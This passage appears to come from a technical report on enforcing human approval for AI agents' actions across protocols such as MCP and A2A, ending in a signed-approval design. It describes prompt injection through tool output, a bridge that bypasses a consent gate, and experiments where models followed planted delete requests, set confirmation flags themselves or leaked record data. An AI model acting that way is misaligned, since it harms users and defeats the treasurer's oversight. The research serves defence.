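| A2A and the Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | The two sets of rules on authority don't match |
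| A2A and A2A, in a federation | 4 | 2 | Delegated authority grows along the way |
| MCP and the Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Text from a tool leads to an action on the user's machine |
| The Agent Network Protocol and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified sender can still send unsafe content |
| The Agent Network Protocol and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified identity doesn't limit delegation |

In the MCP and A2A trace, a tool returns text containing planted instructions, and nothing on the MCP side filters it. The bridge takes in the text and passes work on over A2A, and the receiving agent ends up with more authority than anyone granted it. Neither protocol's log records the whole sequence, because the bridge is outside both protocols.

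### A payment that goes around its consent check

Zheng and Zhang describe in general terms the case closest to the treasurer's problem, in which an operation that needs consent in one protocol travels through another that has no consent step. The payment example below does not come from either paper. Its invariant is "if the server has paid, the treasurer has consented", and the bridge can reach the payment tool over both protocols.

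| Step | Consented | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| An agent requests a 4,200-dollar payment over the first protocol | No | No |
| The gate there holds the request, since the treasurer hasn't answered | No | No |
| The same request reaches the bridge over the second protocol | No | No |
| The bridge calls the payment server with its own credential, and the server pays | No | Yes |

The invariant is false after the last step, although no component has broken a rule. The gate never released the payment, the second protocol has no gate, and the server accepted a valid credential. Coverage failed, as it did when the coding assistant reached the payment server directly. Zheng and Zhang classify the case as a confused deputy, with the bridge in the role of the compiler in Hardy's example.

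AgentThread found its consent bypass between MCP and the Agent Communication Protocol. This is weak evidence about current systems because the Agent Communication Protocol had already merged into A2A and the researchers didn't run this case on software. The same route probably exists between MCP and A2A, since A2A has no consent rule either, but the trace that Zheng and colleagues describe for that pair concerns authority and logging.

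### Running a counterexample on software

To test a counterexample on software, the researchers write an adapter for each protocol's development kit that maps each action in the formal model to a call in the kit. A test program makes the calls in the order of the trace and checks the condition after each one. When the failure is a missing feature, such as a place to attach a consent check, the researchers rely on the kit's source code.

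Of the 80 reported tests, 64 covered development kits for single protocols, seven covered official MCP example servers, and only nine covered a connection. Four of those nine ran one MCP server behind another. One sent a planted instruction from an MCP tool to a coding agent over the Agent Client Protocol, and the other four examined that pair's source code. The other six connections exist only as formal models.

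Replay can also show that a flaw in a protocol's rules does not appear in the software. Of the ten findings on MCP and A2A that the researchers could test this way, nine appeared in the software. The tenth did not, because the HTTP layer underneath MCP made up for session rules that were too weak.

### Duties that the software doesn't enforce

AgentThread also keeps responsibility records, which list a clause, its force, the responsible party, what the development kit enforces, and the kind of gap, if any. Zheng and colleagues made 35 records for four protocols, leaving out the archived Agent Communication Protocol, and found 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification assigns a duty but the kit has no mechanism for it. The Agent Network Protocol's identity check was the only security control with both an owner and enforcement.

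No one is assigned a duty for the bridges between protocols. One MCP record contains the rule that content from a tool must not authorize reading local files or sending data out, but the rule's force is "not specified", its enforcement is "absent", and it has no owner. Someone who finds a bug in a server can report it to the maintainer, but a failure between two protocols has no maintainer to receive the report. Zheng and colleagues think this is why these failures often survive the normal reporting process.

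The 18 gaps in the development kits may not carry over to finished products. A development kit is a library, often without its own user interface, and the application built with it can still show the user a prompt. Finding out whether applications do this requires a separate count of applications.

### What a counterexample proves

If the formal model accurately represents both specifications, a counterexample proves that software can follow them and still reach the bad state. A single counterexample is enough to refute a rule about every payment. TLC checked runs of up to twelve operations with a handful of agents, sessions and messages, but a failure that needs only two agents can also occur in a company with fifty. The thirteen obligations that held are less certain, because a longer run or a third protocol could violate them.

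The failure rate of 30 out of 43 is much less informative, because the researchers chose the obligations and many have no counterpart in any specification. In their March version, 20 of 21 invariants across five models failed. If all twelve controls added since then held, 30 of the other 31 obligations failed, which is nearly the same rate. The fall from 95 to 70 per cent may therefore come from the choice of obligations rather than from any improvement in the protocols. A company also can't use the fraction to estimate how likely its own bridge is to fail, and Zheng and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate how common these failures are.

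Zheng and Zhang wrote that analysing protocols one at a time could not reveal any of the 20 violations. This is true of the traces, which need two protocols, but less true of their causes. In the MCP and A2A case, single-protocol checks had already found both causes, unfiltered tool output and unlimited delegation. This case looks more like a false assumption about the other protocol than like McCullough's counting machines. Neither study describes comparing two runs, so effective refusal remains untested.

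The study also used old protocol versions, including MCP's November 2025 specification. One of its counterexamples depends on a credential that outlives a closed session, and would have to be rebuilt for the July 2026 revision, which is stateless. The consent result probably still holds, since the revision kept the confirmation rules as recommendations (SHOULD).

### A2A with every safeguard turned on

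Lotfi and colleagues use a stricter standard for identifying flaws in A2A 1.0. They assume that every party follows every MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional protection. They count a flaw only if it defeats a security goal stated in the specification and no rule of any strength prevents it. Because the goals come from the specification, it is harder to object that the researchers invented the requirement.

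The pipeline uses language models to turn the specification into 929 statements. The 283 that describe steps or states become a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. Language models then look for flaws in it, and the researchers review the candidates by hand. Of the 15 distinct candidates that passed the automatic checks, 11 were real. A language model given only the specification proposed nine flaws, none of which passed the checks.

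The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6 per cent, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws found. With this precision, the score implies a recall of 100 per cent. But the reviewers judged only the flaws the pipeline proposed, so nobody knows how many it missed.

One finding concerns A2A's context identifiers, which group related tasks. An agent may store the conversation so far under an identifier, including earlier approvals. Each task belongs to the client that created it, but a context has no owner. Another authenticated client that knows the identifier can start a task in the same context, and the agent will use the first client's history in its response. If that history contains the treasurer's approval of one hotel booking, an agent that treats the approval as current could book a second room for somebody else, and both match and freshness would fail. The hotel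 example is an inference from this finding.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that each context belong to its creator unless the creator shares it. They tested this change in Alloy, another tool for finding counterexamples. Alloy found one in the existing rules and none after the change.

### Labels and claims of approval sent over A2A

Formal models leave out how a language model reacts to what it reads. Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, tested this reaction with real models and simulated connections. A model read a customer record over MCP and then either sent a message to a remote A2A agent or stopped. The record contained the same data each time, but it was headed "confidential", had no label, or was headed "public" and "OK to share". A fixed policy forbade sending sensitive content without authorization from the user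 or the task.

Ten records, three versions, four repeats and four models made 480 trials. The table shows how many of the 40 messages or stops in each cell included an exact copy of at least one of six values from the record:

| Model | Confidential | No label | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |

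It is unclear whether the confidential label protects anything, because the models rarely copied data even without a label. The public label made a large difference for Claude Sonnet 5, mostly by changing whether it sent a message. The test did not detect paraphrases, and ten invented records under one policy are not enough to estimate a general rate. Still, the results give bridge developers a reason to be at least as careful about adding a permissive label as about dropping a restrictive one.

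A note saying "already approved" is a permissive label too. In an earlier experiment, Mahapatra had the remote agent falsely claim that approval existed and ask for immediate action, and compared this with a message that approval was pending. In 319 usable trials, no model requested a state-changing tool in either condition, so the test program's block on such requests was never used. Mahapatra rightly declines to count this as resistance, since the models might have requested nothing under any message. The false claim did affect Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped in 95 per cent of the trials with approval pending but in only 25 per cent of those with the claim, where it often ran a read-only diagnostic instead.

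### Counting missing approval steps in MCP software

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured approval at both ends of an MCP connection. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry and looked for destructive tools, which can permanently delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 90 per cent of these tools have no confirmation step in the server (95 per cent confidence interval 82 to 95).

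Even servers that request confirmation often do not require it. In the study, 168 tools used elicitation by default before a destructive action. If the harness cannot pass the request to the user, 38 of them do not run, 30 run anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation flag that the language model can set itself.

Of 41 popular open-source applications and development kits, 32 had no approval step by default, including 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 kits. Twelve of the kits offer an approval option or a place to add one, so the gap that Zheng and colleagues found in kits is often a gap in applications too.

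Yao and colleagues then paired each sampled destructive tool with each application. In 60.7 per cent of pairs, nothing enforced a person's approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, which they assessed from documentation, lowered the figure to 47.5 per cent. Some of the causes are circular, as described earlier. For example, the developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS skip confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but many clients don't.

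The researchers also calculated what would happen if one side changed its defaults:

| Change | Pairs without approval | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | – |
| Every application passes on elicitations | 56.7% | Slightly more prompts |
| Every application prompts unless a tool's annotations mark it as safe | 5.4% | Prompts for harmless tools rise from 32.5% to 82.6% of pairs |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0% | 71.0% of pairs end in a refusal |

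The last change would also block approved actions. In 14.4 per cent of pairs across all 41 harnesses and kits, the server would refuse an action that a person had approved in the harness, because it can't detect that approval.

A live test showed why a confirmation flag isn't an approval if the model can set it. The test ran five inexpensive models in four kits on a list of notes that contained a planted request to delete another note. Four of the models deleted the note in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never attempted to. When the server required a confirmation flag that the planted text didn't mention, the models set it themselves in 127 of 169 attempts.

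These figures describe default settings and count pairs of programs, so they don't show what share of real calls goes unapproved. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications, a much larger sample, and found a blocking approval step in 37.2 per cent. They checked whether the code had such a step, while Yao and colleagues checked whether it was on by default. The two results are close enough to suggest that most open-source MCP applications run tools without asking for human approval.

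*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports an audit of whether the software that runs agents executes the action a person approved. Of eight measurable cases, three passed, one passed in part and four failed. In one failure, an extension in the agent framework CrewAI could change a call's arguments after an earlier extension had approved them. In five cases, restoring an earlier saved state let an action run twice on one approval. Match and freshness can therefore fail inside a single program, even without a bridge.

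The call can also go to the wrong server. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) connected a client to two MCP servers, one genuine and one hostile, that offered a payment tool with the same name. When the client chose the first match, the hostile server received either none or all of 100 calls, depending on the order of the list. When the tool descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, the hostile server received 52. These rates follow almost directly from the selection rules, so they don't predict how often real products would call the wrong server. But an approval for send_payment has to specify the server as well as the payee and amount.

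No published study appears to have followed a person's approval from an A2A task into an MCP tool call, the route the contractor's hotel booking takes. *DelegationBench* (2026) covers when an agent should ask for approval and what it does after an approval or a denial, but not what happens when another agent has to act on that decision. Lotfi and colleagues leave the combination of A2A and MCP to future work.

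## Enforcing approval where the action takes effect

Without waiting for that work, a company can place its approval gate where a request's route matters less. In the payment example, the gate could go in the finance team's harness, a bridge such as a company gateway, the payment server, or the bank, which holds the money.

### Four places for the gate

| Place | Callers it covers | Information about the user and the task | When a new client connects |
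|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Only its own model's calls | The user's login, the conversation and the invoice | The new client bypasses the gate |
| Bridge | Every caller that goes through it | The arguments, and whatever the caller passes on about the user | The gate covers the client only if it has no direct connection |
| Tool server | Every caller of its tools | The credential, the arguments and past calls from all clients | The gate covers the client automatically |
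| System that holds the resource | Every caller, including scripts that don't use MCP | The account, payee and amount, but rarely the reason | The gate covers the client, and any new tool server too |

Enforcement points lower in the table cover more actions but have less information about the task. For example, the bank can hold every payment from the account, but it can't check a payment against the invoice because it never received the invoice.

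A bridge can enforce approval only for callers that have no other route. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy that evaluates every tool call between a model and an MCP server. Its claim of complete mediation holds only if the deployment leaves no other path to the server. The finance team could close off other paths by making the payment server accept only the gateway's credential.

*Kairos* (2026) puts the monitor around the agent's whole machine, where data enters and leaves, so coverage doesn't depend on which interface the agent uses. A gate on tool calls, by contrast, covers only the actions an agent declares. The monitor would catch a script that the finance team's agent wrote to call the bank directly, but it wouldn't cover the coding assistant on a developer's laptop.

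Most approval steps today are in the harness. When Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 41 open-source applications and development kits, the harness prompted for approval in 19.5 per cent of pairs. The server requested it through elicitation in 1.5 per cent, and through a separate channel, such as an approval web page, in 1.1 per cent. A separate channel works with any harness because it needs no support from the client.

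The Agent Payments Protocol checks the user's approval on the payment side. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a trusted screen shows the payment to the user and obtains consent. The shopping agent then carries a signed mandate to a payment provider, which verifies it before issuing a payment token.

### The end-to-end argument, tested on approvals

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the ends of a connection. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check each packet, but the file may also be damaged on a disk, in a program's memory or in a crash, so the application still has to compare the finished copy with the original. Once it does, extra checks inside the network only save some retries.

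"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at MIT. The network there checked data on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But the checks didn't cover data while it was being copied inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped two bytes there about once in every million bytes. Over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, and the owners had to repair them by hand from old listings.

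That gateway resembles a bridge that changes a payment from $4,200 to $4,350 after the treasurer approves it. The wrong amount can arrive even when every system correctly authenticates the one it connects to. A check at the account can compare the payment with what the treasurer approved.

Applying the end-to-end argument to approvals takes care because the harness is also an end of a connection. In *The end-to-end argument and application design*, Clark and Blumenthal distinguish the computers that send and receive data from the people who want something done. If someone in St. Louis has a file copied from San Francisco to Boston, the two computers only act on that person's behalf. By the same reasoning, the ends of an approval are the treasurer and the account, and the harness is an intermediary.

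Clark and Blumenthal also point out that the original argument depends on the ends trusting each other. Where they don't, designers put a function wherever it can be performed reliably, which is why mail providers filter spam before it reaches the recipient. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors argues that where a function belongs depends on who is responsible for it and whom they can trust. Moors would not leave congestion control to the sending computers, because the network is responsible for it and can't rely on them to slow down for everyone's benefit. The finance team is in a similar position to the network because it bears the loss from an unapproved payment, while the travel agent's operator gains a finished booking.

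A file transfer program can detect an error afterwards and try again, but the finance team may never recover a payment, so the check at the account has to come before the payment goes through. With that change, the end-to-end argument supports a final check at the server or the bank. It also allows an earlier prompt in the harness, which can catch a wrong invoice sooner, as long as nobody relies on that prompt to guarantee approval.

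### A sufficient condition

Four premises are enough to guarantee coverage, entitled approver, match and freshness. Here a is an action, and p is its arguments and anything else that determines its effect, such as the supplier's account number. As before, Ent(a, p) is the set of people entitled to approve, and T is how long an approval stays valid.

1. **One gate.** Only the gate can execute an action that the rule covers.
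2. **Exact approval.** The gate executes a with p only if it finds an unused record that names a and p and is no older than T.
3. **Entitled approver.** Only a person in Ent(a, p) can create such a record, by approving exactly that action with those arguments, and each approval creates one record.
4. **Single step.** The gate marks the record as used in the same indivisible step as the execution, and a used record stays used.

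The claim is that all four conditions then hold in every trace, whatever else connects to the system.

*Proof.* Take any execution of a covered action a with arguments p, at position i in the trace. By premise 1, the gate carried it out, which establishes coverage. By premise 2, the gate found an unused record r that names a and p and is no older than T. By premise 3, r came from an earlier event approve(u, a, p) with u in Ent(a, p), so the approver was entitled and the approval matched the action and its arguments. Since r was no older than T, the approval had not expired.

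It remains to show that no earlier execution used the same approval. Suppose one did. By premise 1 the gate carried out that execution too, and by premise 3 it used the same record r. By premise 4, r has been marked as used ever since. But the gate found r unused at position i, which is a contradiction. ∎

The proof doesn't depend on which harness, bridge or protocol is used. A new client can break the guarantee only by making one of the four premises false, so the finance team can check those premises instead of an open-ended list of routes.

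The condition is an inference from the approval formula and machine-checked results about particular designs. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proves that every effect has a complete, current justification when it happens if no write bypasses the final component and each write is one atomic step. That rule lets a grant be reused unless the application makes it consumable, so premise 4 is stricter. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, a policy language for agents, come closer to premise 4 by proving that each protected call consumes one unused permit for that exact call, even if the tool then fails.

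Premise 2 requires a single record that passes every test. Santos-Grueiro shows why separate tests aren't enough, using a case that is easy to adapt to payments. Suppose the treasurer approves paying a supplier's 4,200-dollar invoice to its current bank account. The supplier then changes banks, and the treasurer approves payment to the new account but later withdraws that approval. A gate that checks separately for a live approval of the invoice and for any approval naming the new account will allow the payment, because the first approval passes one check and the withdrawn approval passes the other, even though no live approval covers payment to the new account.

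Making a payment and marking its approval as used in a single step is hard when the payment server checks the approval but the bank moves the money. If the server pays first and crashes before it marks the approval as used, the approval could be used again. Agenra marks the permit as used before it calls the tool and doesn't restore it after a failure. At worst, the treasurer has to approve the payment again.

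Before it asks for approval again, though, the server has to find out whether the bank made the first payment, because a second approval would make a second payment legitimate under the formula. Saltzer and colleagues noted that a network can't suppress the duplicates an application creates by retrying, because they look like different messages to the network. To prevent a duplicate payment, the payment server can include the invoice number in p and have the bank refuse to pay the same invoice twice. The server can't guarantee a single payment without the bank's help, and Santos-Grueiro's *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise excludes exactly-once delivery by outside services from its guarantee.

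### What goes wrong without each premise

| Missing premise | Example | Fault that returns |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | A script keeps its own login to the bank | A client reaches the account without the gate |
| Exact approval | The record names send_payment but no payee or amount | A broad approval covers payments the treasurer never saw |
| Entitled approver | The server accepts any client's report that its user agreed | Software or the wrong person approves |
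| Single step | Two copies of the server find the same record unused, and both pay | An approval is reused |

If the gate comes after the bridge, a bridge that drops the approval flag does no harm, because the gate doesn't rely on the flag. If a bridge changes the amount, the gate finds no matching record and refuses the action.

Released products have sometimes failed to tie an approval to the exact action it was given for. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In twelve, the product executed something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, an approval still applied after a relevant change, such as an edit to the script the user had approved.

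An agent can't be relied on to notice when an approval or a condition behind it lapses. In tests by Santos-Grueiro, the instructions permitted a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and one of these lapsed during the task. Without a notice of the lapse, GPT-5.6 Sol still made the change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made it in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. A gate that checks the approval and its conditions when the action takes effect doesn't need such a notice.

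*Approve What, Exactly?* formally tests the premises on ASU, a gateway that stores each call, shows it to the user and executes only the stored version. When the researchers removed the step that consumes an approval, only the single-use guarantee failed. When they let anyone register the first device for an approver's account, ASU no longer guaranteed that a person had approved the call. Premise 3 therefore depends on how the company registers its approvers as well as how they sign in.

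### Comprehension and refusal

The treasurer can approve a payment to "V-20817" without recognising the supplier, even when all four premises hold. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Agenra, which checks that an approval exists but not whether the reviewer judged well.

The gate's operator can at least control what the screen shows. ASU builds its prompt from the stored call instead of the agent's description. In simulations with misleading descriptions, an approver who compared the prompt with the task let through 3 per cent of unwanted actions, against 54 per cent when the agent wrote the prompt. An approver who believed the agent's explanation did no better with ASU until the researchers removed that explanation from the screen, after which the approver let through 5 per cent. Because all the approvers were simulated, the results are weak evidence about real treasurers,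 but they add to the case for keeping the agent's prose off the approval screen.

The proof also doesn't show that refusals are effective, because it covers only payments that happen. Even with a perfect gate in the server, the harness described earlier that counted refused requests would still delay the hosting company's payment. *Kairos* offers a partial remedy for files by applying a change to a copy that only the agent can access, then to the real files on approval. The agent meanwhile continues as if the change had happened. The monitor can't rewind the agent's context, so it has to notify the agent of a refusal. A payment to an outside supplier can't be tried on a private copy in this way.

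### Reaching the treasurer from any client

The payment server often can't identify the user, because the travel agent's call carries only the booking company's credential. It can still enforce the rule, because the rule requires the treasurer's approval, not the user's, and the server can look up the treasurer from the payment amount.

Some approval rules depend on who made the request, such as a rule that nobody may approve a payment they asked for. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway outside the agent's machine that verifies a signed message from the user and ties later tool calls to that message. This could work well inside one company, but the contractor has no key registered with the finance team, so the server should treat the requester as unknown and apply its strictest rule.

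A form reply also doesn't prove that a person answered, because the server receives only the client's report. Out-of-band confirmation avoids this by getting the answer over a channel that the requesting program doesn't control. For example, the payment server could put the request in an approval queue and notify the treasurer, who would sign in to the server's own page to approve or reject it. The server would then send the client only the outcome.

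The server must already hold the treasurer's contact details. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on fraud using AI-generated messages and voices, warns against verifying a request through a number or link that came with it. It also recommends that two people independently verify any transaction above a set amount.

The treasurer may not need a separate device. *Approve What, Exactly?* found no measurable benefit from confirming on a phone rather than on a trusted screen on the agent's own machine. The experiments didn't test whether that screen could be trusted, so the result doesn't cover a compromised machine. It also doesn't address the finance team's problem, which is that requests come from machines the treasurer never uses.

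### What the account's owner can't see

A server or bank may lack the context to recognise a bad request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the tool is permitted, so nothing in the final call shows that it breaks the instruction.

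They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Arguments, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

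Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reorganising the same facts may also have reduced unsafe approvals, but the adjusted estimate ranged from a 19.7 percentage point decrease to a 3.8 point increase.

For the finance team, this means the harness should send the invoice and the reason for the payment with the request. The approval page can show them as unverified, separately from the payee and amount that the server will use. A treasurer who receives a request from the travel agent may not get this background, and can reasonably refuse until someone supplies it.

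The server also has information that no single harness has, because it handles payments from every client. A payment that looks normal in the travel agent's conversation may be the third payment to the same hotel that week. Clark and Blumenthal make a similar point about mail providers, which can recognise spam by comparing messages sent to many recipients.

### Failing closed without stopping every job

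A gate fails closed if it blocks the action whenever it can't obtain or check an approval. Not every developer chooses this. Yao and colleagues cite a server for Kubernetes, a system that manages applications across many computers. The server's confirmation rules let an action proceed by default if the client can't ask the user. But when the researchers ran the coding agent Codex CLI without an interactive user, it refused their test deletion because nobody could approve it.

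Without an approval queue, overnight jobs stall until someone can approve their requests. With one, a job can submit a payment request at 2 a.m., record the request number and continue with other work, and the server can pay after the treasurer approves at 9 a.m. The approval's lifetime T starts when the treasurer approves, so the overnight wait doesn't count against it. The request needs its own expiry date in case somebody pays the invoice another way.

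For payments that can't wait, the treasurer can give a standing approval, which changes the rule in advance. ASU's version fixes every argument, including the payee, except for short free text and the amount, which is capped. It also limits the number of uses, the total paid and the duration.

An agent may also need an authorized fallback, because without one it may look for its own way around a refusal. In coding tasks set by Santos-Grueiro, the agent lost its permission to publish to a live service but was not told. In eleven of twelve runs with the three strongest models, the gate refused the release and the agent published to a test environment instead. The instructions had named this fallback, and the agent had separate permission to use it.

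### Limits that count every client

Even if all four premises hold, an agent could split a large payment into small ones. The gate in front of the account can keep the running total described earlier, because it handles every client's payments.

The gate has to check and update the running total in a single step. Suppose payments need approval once they total more than $1,000, and two clients each request $600 at the same moment. If the server reads the total for both requests before adding either payment, it sees zero both times and pays out $1,200 without approval. If it finishes one request before starting the next, the second needs approval.

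ASU's default allows five actions other than reading, or 200 dollars, in ten minutes. Beyond that, the user has to approve again, even if they have given a standing approval. These limits would suit a personal assistant better than a finance department. There also needs to be a rule for failed attempts. Agenra counts them toward the limit, which is safer for payments because a payment may have gone through despite an error message.

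Limits can also interact when a company changes them. Shivakumar and colleagues show this with permissions to delete files, and the same problem could affect payments. Suppose one standing permission allows a single payment to the hosting company, the next allows one to a supplier, and the server uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens the hosting permission to cover the supplier, a supplier payment can use it up. The hosting company then can't be paid, but the supplier can be paid again under the second permission. Checking each permission separately would miss this because each still allows only one payment, so the finance team has to test the whole list after a change.

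### Two gates in Spring AI Playground

Spring AI Playground, an application for building and testing agent tools, shows that developers can get much of this from existing parts. Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval* describes one approval flag for each tool and two gates that read it. A dialog opens when the application's own chat calls a tool, and the server requests approval through elicitation when an outside MCP client calls the same tool.

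The design fails closed. The server denies the call if the client can't show the question, and it treats an error or a closed dialog as a refusal. The chat dialog allows two minutes for an answer. After a refusal, the model gets a message that the tool didn't run and shouldn't be called again for this request.

A developer can also put a third-party tool behind the gates by wrapping it and offering it through the Playground's own server. This covers every client that uses the wrapped version. If the original server still accepts other connections, clients can bypass the gates by calling it directly. To prevent this, a finance team would have to make its payment server accept connections only from the Playground.

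The two gates could both prompt the user for one call, because the chat reaches tools through the Playground's own server. To prevent this, the server skips its own prompt if the caller's client information matches the name of the internal client. But MCP clients supply that information about themselves, and the documentation mentions no other check at this step. A safer design would have the chat obtain a one-time token when the user clicks approve, and have the server skip its prompt only if it receives that token with the exact call the user approved.

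Neither gate would send the approval request to the treasurer, because each prompts the person using the program that made the call. That is usually the right person when a developer works alone. To reach the treasurer, the payment server would need its own approval queue.

### Checks for each new client or bridge

The finance team should run these checks on a test account before it gives a new client or bridge access to real money:

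1. List every credential, login and script that can make the payment server or the bank pay.
2. From the new client, request a payment just above the threshold. It should wait, and the treasurer should receive the payee, account and amount.
3. Change the amount after the treasurer approves. The gate should refuse the changed call.
4. Send one approved payment twice, to different copies of the server. Only one should go through.
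5. Refuse one request, let another expire, and disconnect the client during a third. No money should move, and no reservation should remain.
6. From two clients, request payments that exceed the threshold only when added together. One should need approval.

When the finance harness is the only client, the list in check 1 has one entry, and an approval gate in the harness can pass the remaining checks.

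The coding assistant adds a second credential to the list. If the gate stays in the harness, check 2 fails, because either the server pays immediately or the approval prompt goes to the developer instead of the treasurer. The quickest fix is still to remove send_payment from the assistant's credential, so that the harness's gate covers every payment again until another client is added. Moving the gate into the payment server lasts longer, and the team can then turn off the harness's prompt so that the treasurer doesn't have to approve each payment twice.

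The travel agent needs to make payments, so the team can't remove the tool. With the gate in the server, the 1,850-dollar hotel payment waits in the treasurer's queue, and the contractor can't release it with a click. The team should also run check 2 from the contractor's assistant to make sure that "pending" doesn't change to "paid" on the way back. The team can't complete check 5 alone, because the hotel may charge a cancellation fee if the travel agent reserves the room before the treasurer refuses, and only the booking company can prevent that.

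Check 1 may also reveal that two employees can pay through the bank's website. The payment server doesn't cover payments made there, so the team would have to remove those employees' logins or have the bank require the treasurer's approval.

Santos-Grueiro assigns each fact to the party with authority over it and the final check to the service that holds the resource. Applied to the payment example, this gives:

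| Duty | Owner |
|---|---|
| Set the threshold and the list of approvers | Finance team |
| Close other routes to the account | Finance team, with the bank |
| Hold payments, match and consume approvals, and keep totals | Payment server's operator |
| Show the treasurer the payee, account and amount | Payment server's operator |
| Supply the invoice and the reason for the payment | Developers of the harness or agent that makes the request |
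| Pass on arguments, "pending" and "refused" unchanged | Operator of each bridge, including the booking company |
| Run the six checks before issuing a credential | Payment server's operator |

The payment server's operator should be responsible for the checks because it can withhold a credential until they pass. The finance team has no such control over the agents that the booking company connects on its side, so the contract between the two companies has to cover those agents.

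## Signed approvals that travel with a request

The payment server's approval queue covers only that server. A treasurer who also approves refunds, payroll changes and new suppliers, each on a different server, would have to watch four queues. The company could instead run one approval service that sends requests to the treasurer, and have every server check the answer. But the answer would then pass through untrusted harnesses and bridges, so the treasurer has to sign it.

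A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A bridge can still lose or delay a signed approval, but it can't change the amount from 4,200 dollars to 4,350 without causing the check to fail.

### An approval in seven fields

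Suppose the clerk's harness sends a request to pay supplier V-20817 for the March invoice. The approval service shows the treasurer the supplier's name and account number, and the amount to be paid. When the treasurer approves, their device signs a message with seven fields. This set of fields is an inference from the six conditions, although existing standards contain most of them.

| Field | Value in the example | What can go wrong without it |
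|---|---|---|
| Action | send_payment | An approval to draft a payment, with the same arguments, releases the money |
| Digest of the arguments | Computed from the payee, account, amount, currency and invoice number | The approval fits any amount and any payee |
| Approver | The treasurer | The server can't look up whether the signer has authority |
| Requester | The finance team's harness | Any program with a copy can use the approval |
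| Intended server | The finance team's payment server | Two servers each accept it once, and the supplier gets 8,400 dollars |
| Expiry | 11:00 today | The payment goes out months later, after the supplier has withdrawn the invoice |
| One-time number | A long random number | A resent call looks like a new approval, and the server pays twice |

A digest is a short value computed from longer data, designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. Before computing the digest, the software has to combine the arguments unambiguously. If it just joins the payee and the amount, "V-20817" and "4200" become "V-208174200", but so do "V-2081" and "74200". The treasurer's signature would then also be valid for a payment of 74,200 dollars to another supplier. Labelling each argument and recording its length prevents this. *Protocols*, a chapter of a security textbook by Ross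 Anderson (not the author of the 1972 Air Force study), gives the rule that data should have only one possible interpretation.

Who is making the request matters least for payments, because the money goes to the same supplier whichever program presents the approval. It matters more for a tool that returns a salary file, because who is making the request determines who can read the file.

The same chapter gives a well-known example of a missing expiry. In Needham and Schroeder's 1978 protocol, a trusted server gives Alice a certificate that introduces her to Bob. Bob can't tell how old the certificate is, so Alice could wait a year before using it. If she loses her job in the meantime, the server needs a list of everyone to warn. Kerberos, a later system based on this protocol, added timestamps, which work only while the computers' clocks roughly agree.

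### The server's checks in order

When a payment call arrives with a signed approval attached, the server runs these checks and refuses the call if any of them fails:

1. Find the named approver's public key in the server's own records and verify the signature over all the fields.
2. Confirm that the approval names this server.
3. Confirm, by the server's own clock, that the approval hasn't expired.
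4. Compare the action with the call, compute a digest of the arguments the server is about to execute, and compare that too.
5. Confirm that the caller's credential belongs to the named requester.
6. Look up whether the approver may approve this action with these arguments.
7. In one indivisible step, confirm that the one-time number is unused and mark it as used. Then pay.

The server checks the signature first because it can't rely on any field until that check passes. The public key has to come from the server's own records, since anyone can make a key and attach it to a call. The server marks the number as used only after the other checks pass, because doing so earlier would waste a good approval on a call with a mistyped amount. It needs to store each number only until the approval expires.

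These checks establish three of the four premises of the sufficient condition for a gate in front of the account. They can't establish the fourth, that only the gate can pay, because a script with its own bank login can pay without running them.

### Keys with more than one use

Even if all seven fields are correct, the design can fail if the treasurer's key is also used for something else. Ross Anderson's lecture slides *Crypto protocols* (2023) illustrate this with a payment scheme from the 1990s. A customer orders something, the merchant computes a digest X of the order, amount and date, and the customer signs X. A website might also ask visitors to prove their age by signing a random-looking number with the same key. If that number is a coin dealer's X for an order of gold coins, the signature also authorizes payment for the coins. The customer can't tell, because X looks like any other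 random number.

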